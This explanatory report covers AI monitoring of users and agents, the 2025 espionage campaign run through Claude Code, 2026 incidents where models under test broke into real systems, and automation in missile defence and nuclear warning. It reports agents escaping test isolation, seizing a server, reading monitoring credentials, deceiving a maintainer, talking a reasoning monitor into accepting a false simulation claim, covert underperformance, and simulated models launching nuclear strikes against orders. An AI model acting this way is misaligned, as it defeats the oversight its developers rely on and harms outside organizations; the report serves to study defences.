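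Heaton advises such firms to begin with basic measures like those AISI recommends, and to retire or isolate equipment that no longer gets updates. A director needs only an afternoon to approve a time for patching, but some of the other work is harder, such as retiring or isolating an unsupported machine that the firm depends on.

Cyber Shield would start with government and critical sectors, so small firms would get its agents late, if at all. They could benefit from its national functions much sooner. If a network operator blocks a malicious domain for everyone, it protects even a bakery whose owner has never heard of the programme, just as Cloudflare's filter protected websites that had not yet installed the PHP patch. The owner doesn't have to do anything, but also has no say in the block and may not know whom to call if it is a mistake.

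## AI companies using AI to monitor their users and agents

An AI company can see what all its customers do with its models, while a hospital can see attacks only on its own network, so the company may notice an attacker before any victim does. Anthropic and OpenAI look for attackers partly with monitors, AI systems that read the activity of users or other AI systems and flag what looks harmful. In 2026 both companies also had to watch their own models more closely, because some of those models had broken into real organizations' computers during tests.

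### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded and attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

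People chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, broke in and sorted the stolen data, stopping at a few points for an operator's approval. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. This figure measures effort, and people still made the most important decisions, such as whether to begin an intrusion and what to steal. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

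The operators had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. This deception worked until the attack had gone on long enough to trigger detection. Anthropic does not say whether a person or a program detected the attack, so it is unclear whether the company needed AI to notice it. After the detection, its staff spent ten days establishing the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and warning targets as they went. They used Claude "extensively" to analyse the data.

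Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure* summarizes an analysis by the consultancy Thoughtworks that discusses security specialists' scepticism about Anthropic's claims. Outsiders had little to check, because Anthropic named no victims, gave no evidence for the link to China and published none of the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same intruders. Anthropic also sells AI, and its account of the campaign recommends AI for defence. These are good reasons to treat the attribution and the 80 to 90 per cent figure as one company's estimates, but weaker reasons to doubt that the campaign happened, since it was embarrassing for Anthropic to admit that spies had used its product.

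If the account is right, it fits the results from AISI's test networks. Claude spent hours on each stage, so the attack was slow enough for people to follow, but a few operators could attack many organizations at once.

Later reports by AI companies cover more kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. In May 2026 Google caught hackers who had used AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw, according to Fortune (2026). Such reports show that companies catch serious misuse, but not how much they miss, because a company can only count the operations it finds. Their monitoring also misses people who run open-weight models themselves, so it covers less of the threat as those models catch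 up with closed ones.

### Why monitoring needs automation

In a hypothetical example, an AI company handles 100 million sessions a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor catches 95 per cent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, which produces 95 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones each day. If a person needs five minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes about 8,300 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 1,000 people.

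About one alert in a thousand is genuine, and reviewers who see so many false alarms may well start to dismiss the real ones. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one innocent session in a million.

A more practical answer is to add a second automated stage, in which a slower, more capable model reads each flagged session closely before a person sees it. Suppose this model passes on 90 per cent of the true alerts. The table shows how the result depends on the share of false alerts it passes on.

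| Arrangement | Malicious sessions that reach a reviewer | False alerts that reach a reviewer | Hours of review a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read every session | 100 | – | 8.3 million | About 1 million |
| One monitor | 95 | 100,000 | 8,300 | 1,040 |
| Second stage passes on 10% of false alerts | 86 | 10,000 | 840 | 105 |
| Second stage passes on 1% of false alerts | 86 | 1,000 | 90 | 11 |

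In the last row, eleven people can do the work and about one alert in 13 is genuine, but the company misses 14 malicious sessions a day, up from five. The second stage may also do worse than the table assumes. False alerts fall mostly on customers whose honest work looks like an attack, especially security staff, and a model that reads the same text may flag those sessions for the same reasons.

Treating each session separately also discards evidence. If a monitor has only a 5 per cent chance of flagging each of an attacker's sessions, independently of the others, it has a 95 per cent chance of flagging at least one in 60. This may be why the 2025 campaign's length led to its detection. However, an honest customer with 60 sessions would have about a 6 per cent chance of at least one false alert, so the company can't simply ban everyone the monitor flags once.

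In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran a two-stage search to find out whether its models had reached the internet during tests. It first scanned about 481 million records of the models' activity for signs such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records that the scan had flagged. At five minutes per record, that review would have taken more than 400 people a year. Both stages needed automation, but only the second needed a capable model, because an ordinary text search can find the signs used in the first.

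### Models that entered real systems during tests

Developers measure a model's hacking ability with many of its safeguards switched off, and usually try to isolate the test from the internet. Between July and September 2026, four AI companies and AISI disclosed that models had gone after real targets during such tests.

| Models and targets | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
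| OpenAI models; Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | 11–13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection noticed that week; an OpenAI security tool raised an alert on 19 July, and staff made the connection on 20 July |
| Three Claude models; three organizations | From April | Anthropic found the cases on 24 July, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6; outside systems | January | Anthropic found it in August, while collecting records for an outside evaluator |
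| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; people and projects on GitHub | 25–28 July | AISI's general security monitoring noticed on 28 July |
| OpenAI models; a real website | Before August | The testing company Irregular found it; OpenAI disclosed it on 4 August |
| Meta's Muse Spark; another company | Before August | The Information, a news site, reported it in early August, and Meta confirmed it |
| Google's Gemini; three companies | May | Google knew by July and confirmed it on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked |

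In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after a shared software server crashed, they found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again, and by 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

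OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in 23 days after the alert on 27 June. Ordinary security monitoring had detected the activity that day and again on 5 July, but the people who received the alerts did not understand how serious it was. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time that the agents were cooperating. A more capable monitor might have shown them this, but an instruction to stop any test that attacks the company's own network would also have helped.

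Hugging Face, the victim, used AI more successfully. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to separate real warning signs from daily noise. Staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. Even so, the intruders had moved through several of the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

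Hugging Face had first tried commercial frontier models for the analysis, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence was full of attack commands. The false-alarm problem from the example thus obstructed a defender during an emergency. The company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had detected the intrusion. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store that most Python software comes from. PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real computers had run it, and Mythos 5 had used one of them to get into a security company's systems. The AI agent that first searched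 Anthropic's records also missed a group of tests with internet access, which included the January incident.

AISI's incident differs from the others because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, all but two of them by Mythos 5. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its human maintainer, who refused the code. A security tool detected suspicious traffic leaving the test system, and staff ended every run within an hour. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and nothing had been monitoring the agents as they worked.

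Less has been published about the remaining cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models entered a website with the same name as the fictional company in the test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's case to a configuration error. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google's Gemini guessed passwords in one run and found exposed login details in two others. Google says the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who keeps a list of these incidents, notes that Google had decided its own incidents did not warrant disclosure. He also lists cases that outside researchers made public in September, including an attack by OpenAI agents on the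 software store RubyGems in May.

These incidents show that simpler tools can detect some of what a frontier model does. AISI's first alert concerned a type of network traffic, and OpenAI's concerned scanning and unusual account activity. Detecting these did not require a model as capable as the one under test. The incidents are not a fair test of AI monitors, however, because the companies had left most of their AI monitors out of the tests.

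### How capable a monitor has to be

The case for a highly capable monitor is that it has to understand what it reads. A weak model might miss a new kind of attack or accept an excuse that a more capable one would question. If that is right, premise 2 of the four-step argument, that only AI of comparable capability can defend against an AI attacker, also applies to AI that monitors other AI.

But a monitor has an easier job than the agent it watches, because it only has to detect that something is wrong, often with plenty of evidence, while an attacker has to find a way in. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed, and failed attempts leave traces too. GLM-5.2 could reconstruct the attack even though AISI had placed it months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. Reconstructing an attack afterwards is easier than stopping it in time,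 but it still requires understanding what a stronger model did.

A monitor probably needs to be more capable when the harm isn't visible outside the agent's own work. A fixed rule can catch an agent that connects to a forbidden address, but to catch an agent that does its job badly on purpose, the monitor has to know how well the agent could have done it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed one kind of covert underperformance. Where agents could underperform in this way, a monitor may need to be about as capable as the agent, or people may need another way to check the result.

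Anthropic's tests of its own monitors suggest that capability isn't everything. It ran several on the records of its three main incidents:

- Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.
- The cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents.
- The safeguards that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three.
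- New monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event caught the others but missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most.

The last monitor failed because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's actions one at a time, without its earlier reasoning. These copies were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real. They were as capable as the agent, so the difference must have come from what each had read beforehand. A monitor capable of spotting a problem can therefore miss it because it has read the agent's account.

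The same result shows that a model can sometimes catch a mistake made by another copy of itself. But a monitor and an agent from one model family may share a bias that a change of context does not remove. Anthropic found signs that both Mythos 5 and an internal research model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, though this has become less common in newer Claude models. A Claude monitor might therefore explain away the same evidence as a Claude agent, a risk of common-cause failure like the one in Bun's translation.

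AI companies can't easily avoid this risk with their newest models. The only monitor as capable as the strongest model in the world is that model, or a closely related one from the same company. A rival's model would have different faults, but the company would have to show its rival the private reasoning of an unreleased product. An open-weight model from elsewhere avoids that problem but is some months behind. It is probably more practical to combine a capable monitor from the same family with weaker ones from other families, and with security tools that contain no language model.

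Monitors that use different models are still not independent if they run on the same systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI now wants several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another.

### Access and authority

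A company with the example's traffic already relies on AI to monitor its users. Without the first monitor, a million people would have to read sessions, and in practice nobody would read most of them. The monitor needs very wide access because it reads what customers write, but the only authority it needs is to raise an alert. So only the first half of premise 3, that defensive AI needs both wide access and authority to act, applies to this monitor.

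Companies are giving monitors more control over AI agents, because an alert is of little use if nobody answers it in time. OpenAI has extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to the training and testing of its frontier models, and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded. AISI is adding monitors that can block an agent's actions during a test.

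OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. Its staff had already received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Automatic shutdown is meant for alerts that nobody answers, so it would not have helped if someone had answered and again let the test continue.

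Stopping a test is also one of the easier actions to automate under the NCSC's five criteria, because it affects few systems and the company can reverse it by running the test again. Blocking a customer is riskier. Most people who are wrongly blocked lose a little time, but a security team that loses access to its AI model during an attack, as Hugging Face did, may suffer much greater harm.

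## Missile defence and nuclear warning: one automated, the other not

A warship's crew may have only about 30 seconds before an anti-ship missile hits, compared with the 30 minutes OpenAI gives its staff to check a serious alert. Armed forces have therefore let machines fire at incoming missiles since around 1980, decades before language models. Nuclear warnings also leave little time to respond, but most states with nuclear weapons have promised that a person will decide whether to launch them.

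### The time budget of a warship

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the earth hides it until it is close. A radar can first detect it at a distance of roughly 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar at 15 metres and a missile at five, this gives about 25 kilometres. A missile travelling at 850 metres a second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, covers that distance in 29 seconds. A US Navy training text, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, puts the time between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it at less than a minute.

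The ship's interceptor also needs time to reach the missile. Suppose it averages 700 metres a second (an invented figure). If the ship fires six seconds after detection, the interceptor meets the missile nine kilometres away. If an officer takes another ten seconds to check the display and approve the shot, the two meet five kilometres away, leaving hardly any time for a second shot if the first misses. If several missiles came at once, an officer who needed ten seconds for each approval would still be working on the third when the missiles arrived.

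### How Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot divide the decision

The US Navy's Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that serves as a ship's last defence. Aegis is the larger combat system that connects a ship's radar to its long-range missiles, and Patriot is the US Army's land-based defence against aircraft and missiles. All three can fire without waiting for a person, but their crews have different amounts of control.

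| System | What the machine does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Searches, tracks, judges the threat, fires and checks whether it hit | Switches the system on, and can override it |
| Aegis | Tracks many targets, and can act automatically against those that meet set conditions | Sets the conditions in advance, or keeps the decision to fire |
| Patriot, semi-automatic mode | Classifies targets and supports the engagement | Must authorize each engagement |
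| Patriot, automatic mode | Classifies targets and fires | Can stop an engagement, or abort a missile in flight |

The description of Phalanx comes from another training text, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*. Kunstmann (2025), writing for the Navy in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, says Phalanx's designers wanted it to respond faster than people can. NAVSEA, the command that builds the Navy's ships, describes Aegis as automation that reduces dependence on operators. With Aegis, much of the human judgement happens in advance, when the crew decides which combinations of speed, height and direction should trigger an automatic response.

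These systems support premise 1 of the four-step argument, that attacks can be too fast for people to stop, but not premise 2, that only comparably capable AI can stop them. They were in service by the mid-1980s and worked by fixed rules. They have the authority to kill, as premise 3 would predict, but only within a narrow job. A Phalanx gun, for example, can't read the ship's email or change its course. Fixed rules may not be enough against an attacker that changes tactics, which is one reason armed forces want to use AI against drones.

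Patriot's automatic mode also shows how rules that suit one setting can fail in another. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on the author's 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist for the US Army. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the rules for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and in a nuclear war the army would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates lower, among friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies found its rules too "brittle" for ordinary air defence, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The first guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

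In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles came in too fast for a crew to direct each step, so the army switched its missile defence system to automatic. Crews reported several near misses with friendly aircraft, but none ended in a loss. According to Hawley, the army came home with too much confidence in the system.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), states that the Patriot battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Tornado's descent matched the profile programmed for such missiles, and it had not answered the battery's "identification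 friend or foe" signal, to which friendly aircraft automatically reply with a code.

The crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

Several earlier failures had made that decision likely:

- The criteria in the computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq.
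- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show.
- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so the crew had a poor picture of who else was in the air.

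The inquiry also criticized the training, which taught crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Crews had practised recognizing general threats but not identifying false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The American investigation was more lenient. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the existing rules.

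According to the British account, a human made the decision and had twice as long to make it as a ship has against a fast missile. But nearly all the crew's information came from the computer whose output they were supposed to check.

After the loss, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference created a false track that the system identified as a ballistic missile. Hawley explains that the tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were on automatic. The first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

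An army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight. The extra safeguard had changed what an ordinary order meant, and the people giving the order had no practice with the change.

### What the investigators concluded about training and trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. The board blamed the losses partly on poor identification equipment and weak links between air defence systems. It also concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

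Patriot wrongly engaged friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties, or only about once in 20,000. But it made just 11 engagements in all, so 18 per cent of them hit a friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same number of mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. It is therefore reasonable for a crew to trust the computer completely in a mass attack, but unwise on a quiet night with friendly aircraft overhead.

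The board proposed giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley agrees about trust and training but is less hopeful about what operators can do, because he thinks people are very bad at supervising a machine that rarely needs them. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study after the losses, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Hawley, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the rules require.

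The army added oversight to the decision to engage, put cases like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before, that the army still reassigned people before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile hits, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot protected. Hawley still supports near-autonomous operation against large numbers of ballistic missiles, because an operator checking each one would be overwhelmed.

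### The USS Vincennes

More human control would not have saved Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but Captain Will Rogers gave the order to fire, about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

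The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports the official finding that the crew misread Aegis data. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending at a fighter's speed. Time ran its article on the verdict under the headline *Blaming Men, Not Machines*.

The way the computer presented its data may also have contributed to the crew's mistake. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how Aegis matched the airliner to a track number from another ship, the USS *Sides*, and gave the airliner's old number to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Rogers asked about the old number, he heard that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which was correct for the jet. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines this mix-up as one possible explanation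 for the mistake.

The captain of the *Sides*, David Carlson, had looked at the same aircraft on an older radar and judged it to be an airliner. He did not tell the *Vincennes*, because he assumed that Aegis gave Rogers a better picture than the *Sides* had.

In 2003 people believed a computer that was wrong. In 1988 the *Vincennes*'s computer measured correctly, but its crew, under fire, misunderstood the measurements. The one officer who had the correct answer deferred to a machine he could not see. A rule that a person must approve each shot would have changed nothing on the *Vincennes*, because a person already approved the shots there.

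### The rules in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets out US policy on autonomous weapons. It dates from 2012 and was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. New weapons of this kind normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

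Defences like Phalanx are exempt from that extra review if they meet four conditions:

1. An operator supervises the weapon and can stop it.
2. It selects objects, such as missiles, as its targets, and not people.
3. It provides local defence, either of a fixed site with people in it or of a crewed ship or vehicle that carries the weapon.
4. The attack is "time-critical", leaving too little time for ordinary control, or a "saturation" attack, with more targets than operators can handle one by one.

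Even with the exemption, commanders and operators must still be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But that phrase is vague, as was an older requirement for "positive human control" over air defences. Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the older requirement, and in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

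The directive's wording may have changed recently. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 the president signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and said that people routinely confuse the directive's categories.

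In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would define "human judgment" more concretely. Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe return to manual control, and records of how they selected their targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. Such a database might have helped with Patriot, whose close calls in 1991 led to no change before 2003. However, the office that would test these weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

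### Three false alarms

Nuclear warning gives people more time than missile defence does, but still very little. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can take 15 minutes or less. Warning centres spend some of that time checking the alarm and reaching the president, and a president who wants to launch land-based missiles before they are destroyed must also allow time for the order to reach them. That can leave the president less than ten minutes to decide.

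Machines detect the launch and pass on the warning, and several times those machines have been wrong.

| Date | What the warning system showed | Cause | What gave the mistake away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet attack on the United States | A test scenario had got into the live computers of the US-Canadian air defence command | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles on US command posts' screens | A faulty computer chip | The screens disagreed with one another, and the sensors showed nothing |
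| 26 September 1983 | One US missile launch, then four more | Sunlight on high clouds had misled a new Soviet satellite system | Five missiles made little sense as a first strike, and ground radar did not confirm them |

False warnings of a missile attack led fighters to take off in 1979 and bomber crews to start their engines in 1980. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, told his superiors that another such warning was a false alarm before he could be sure.

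A rule that launched missiles whenever the warning computers reported an attack would have started a nuclear war in each case. Preventing one may not have required a person, since a rule that required both satellites and radar to report the missiles would not have launched in any of the three cases. But engineers would have had to think of that rule in advance and know that both kinds of sensor could not fail together. Petrov could reason that a country starting a nuclear war would not begin with five missiles, which probably no one had programmed a computer to consider.

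Missile defence is also easier to test than nuclear warning. The army can fire practice missiles at Patriot and learn how often it fails. Engineers know something about the false alarms of nuclear warning systems, but they can only estimate how the systems would perform in a real nuclear attack, because none has happened to a country with a modern system.

### Forces that survive a first strike

The rule for automating a cyber defence can also explain why states refuse to automate their response to a nuclear warning. A defender should act at once only if the probability *q* that an alert is genuine is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*), where *C* is the harm from acting on a false alarm and *L* is the extra harm from waiting when the alert is genuine.

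For nuclear warning, *q* is tiny in ordinary times. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million and that the warning system produces one serious false alarm every two years. Over a million days, there would be about one real attack and 1,370 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,400 would be real. In a crisis *q* is higher, but a nervous leader is also more likely to believe a false alarm.

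*C* is a nuclear war that nobody intended. A state can change *L* but not *C*. If an enemy's first strike would destroy all of the state's weapons, it can't retaliate if it waits, so *L* is very large and the state is under pressure to launch on a warning alone. If *L* equals *C*, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the state can retaliate just as well the next day, *L* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100 per cent, so the state can wait until it is certain.

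Submarines provide most of this security, because an enemy cannot find them to destroy them. Strategists call the result a secure second strike. A warship has no equivalent, because it may be lost if the missile gets through. Phalanx can also shoot down the incoming missile, whereas a nuclear launch does not stop missiles already on their way. There is therefore much less reason to hurry a nuclear launch, provided the weapons would survive an attack.

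The protection is incomplete because the United States still keeps missiles in fixed silos and the option of launching them before an attack could destroy them. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Arms Control Today, 2018), the nuclear policy researcher Bruce Blair describes exercises and real missile alerts in which the emergency call failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which would have left the president alone on the call with the head of Strategic Command, whose job is to explain the options for a strike.

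AI might also weaken the protection. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews fears that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence were behind them. But leaders act on what they think *L* in the formula is, so a state that merely believes its forces are vulnerable may be quicker to fire in a crisis, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

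### The Soviet Perimeter system

Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent for automating launch decisions. The system, Perimeter, went into service in 1985, and most accounts describe it as only partly automatic. Leaders would activate it in a crisis. Its sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether the high command could still communicate. If there had been explosions and the command had gone silent, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit the launch order to the surviving missiles.

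Perimeter kept people in the loop, though they may have had very little information and been strongly expected to obey. Unlike an automatic response to a warning, it was meant to let a leader who doubted an alarm wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the first strike killed the whole government. Here automation reduced *L*, and with it the pressure to launch on a false alarm. The danger was that something other than an attack might set off the sensors and cause the silence.

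A weaker state might find a fully automatic version attractive. If it has few weapons and no submarines that can hide, it may doubt that its leaders would live long enough to respond. Rendall and colleagues worry about such states, especially those losing ground to their rivals.

### Promises and law since 2024

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists this and similar statements by seven nuclear-armed states, but none from Israel or North Korea.

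The statements from 2025 and 2026 mostly repeat the principle of human control. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 called for people to control weapons systems and take ultimate responsibility. In February 2026 India's foreign secretary said that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. In May the Trump administration told other governments that a human would remain in the loop "in all cases", for both informing and carrying out the president's decision. Russia said that human judgement played a decisive role.

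The Biden–Xi statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American promise also covers the information that reaches the president, though AI may still produce that information as long as a person is involved. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that states share no definition of "human control" or "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association adds that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

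US law is narrower than the president's promise. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. This wording covers the steps after a decision but not the warning and advice that come before it.

The Senate committee's draft of June 2026 would go further and prohibit using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help with nuclear targeting, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the whole defence bill on 8 December, but its announcement does not mention the nuclear provision.

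### Language models in simulated crises

The draft ban matters partly because experiments suggest that AI may not be reliably cautious in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat, in charge of imaginary countries.

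Each game had eight countries, all run by copies of the same model, and lasted 14 turns. The researchers told each copy that it was making military and foreign policy decisions for its country. Each copy could choose from a list of actions that ranged from sending messages and negotiating trade agreements to cyberattacks, invasion and nuclear strikes. Another language model then described the consequences. The games began with no crisis, an invasion or a cyberattack. Rivera and colleagues ran each of these three scenarios ten times with each of five models, for a total of 150 games.

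All five models escalated to a statistically significant degree at the start, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models took violent or nuclear action in rare cases.

The experiment is better evidence that such behaviour can occur than of how often it would. Ten games are very few for measuring a rare event. A model that would use nuclear weapons in a quarter of all games still has about a 6 per cent chance of not using them in any of ten. The models are also old, a nuclear strike was on their list of actions at every turn, and they may have treated the games as fiction. Because every country ran on the same model, the games can't show how a model would respond to a more cautious opponent. There were also no games played by people for comparison.

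In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. This makes it harder to attribute the first experiment's results to flaws in early models, although the models in the 2025 study were also old by late 2026.

In both experiments the models made the decisions themselves, which no government has said it wants. A more useful experiment for current policy would give experienced officials a model's advice and measure how often they rejected it when it was wrong.

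### When AI prepares every option

A government could keep its promise of human control and still leave very little to the person in charge. AI could analyse the satellite data, estimate the probability of an attack, list the possible responses and recommend one before the president made the final choice.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have refused to fire, but they had one minute to decide and one symbol on a screen, which they had been trained to trust. Petrov's formal role was smaller, since he could only report to his superiors. But he knew that the satellite system was new, he had an idea of what a real attack would look like, and radar operators elsewhere could check the result. If software had combined all the evidence into a single line reading "attack, 98 per cent", he would have had much less reason to doubt it.

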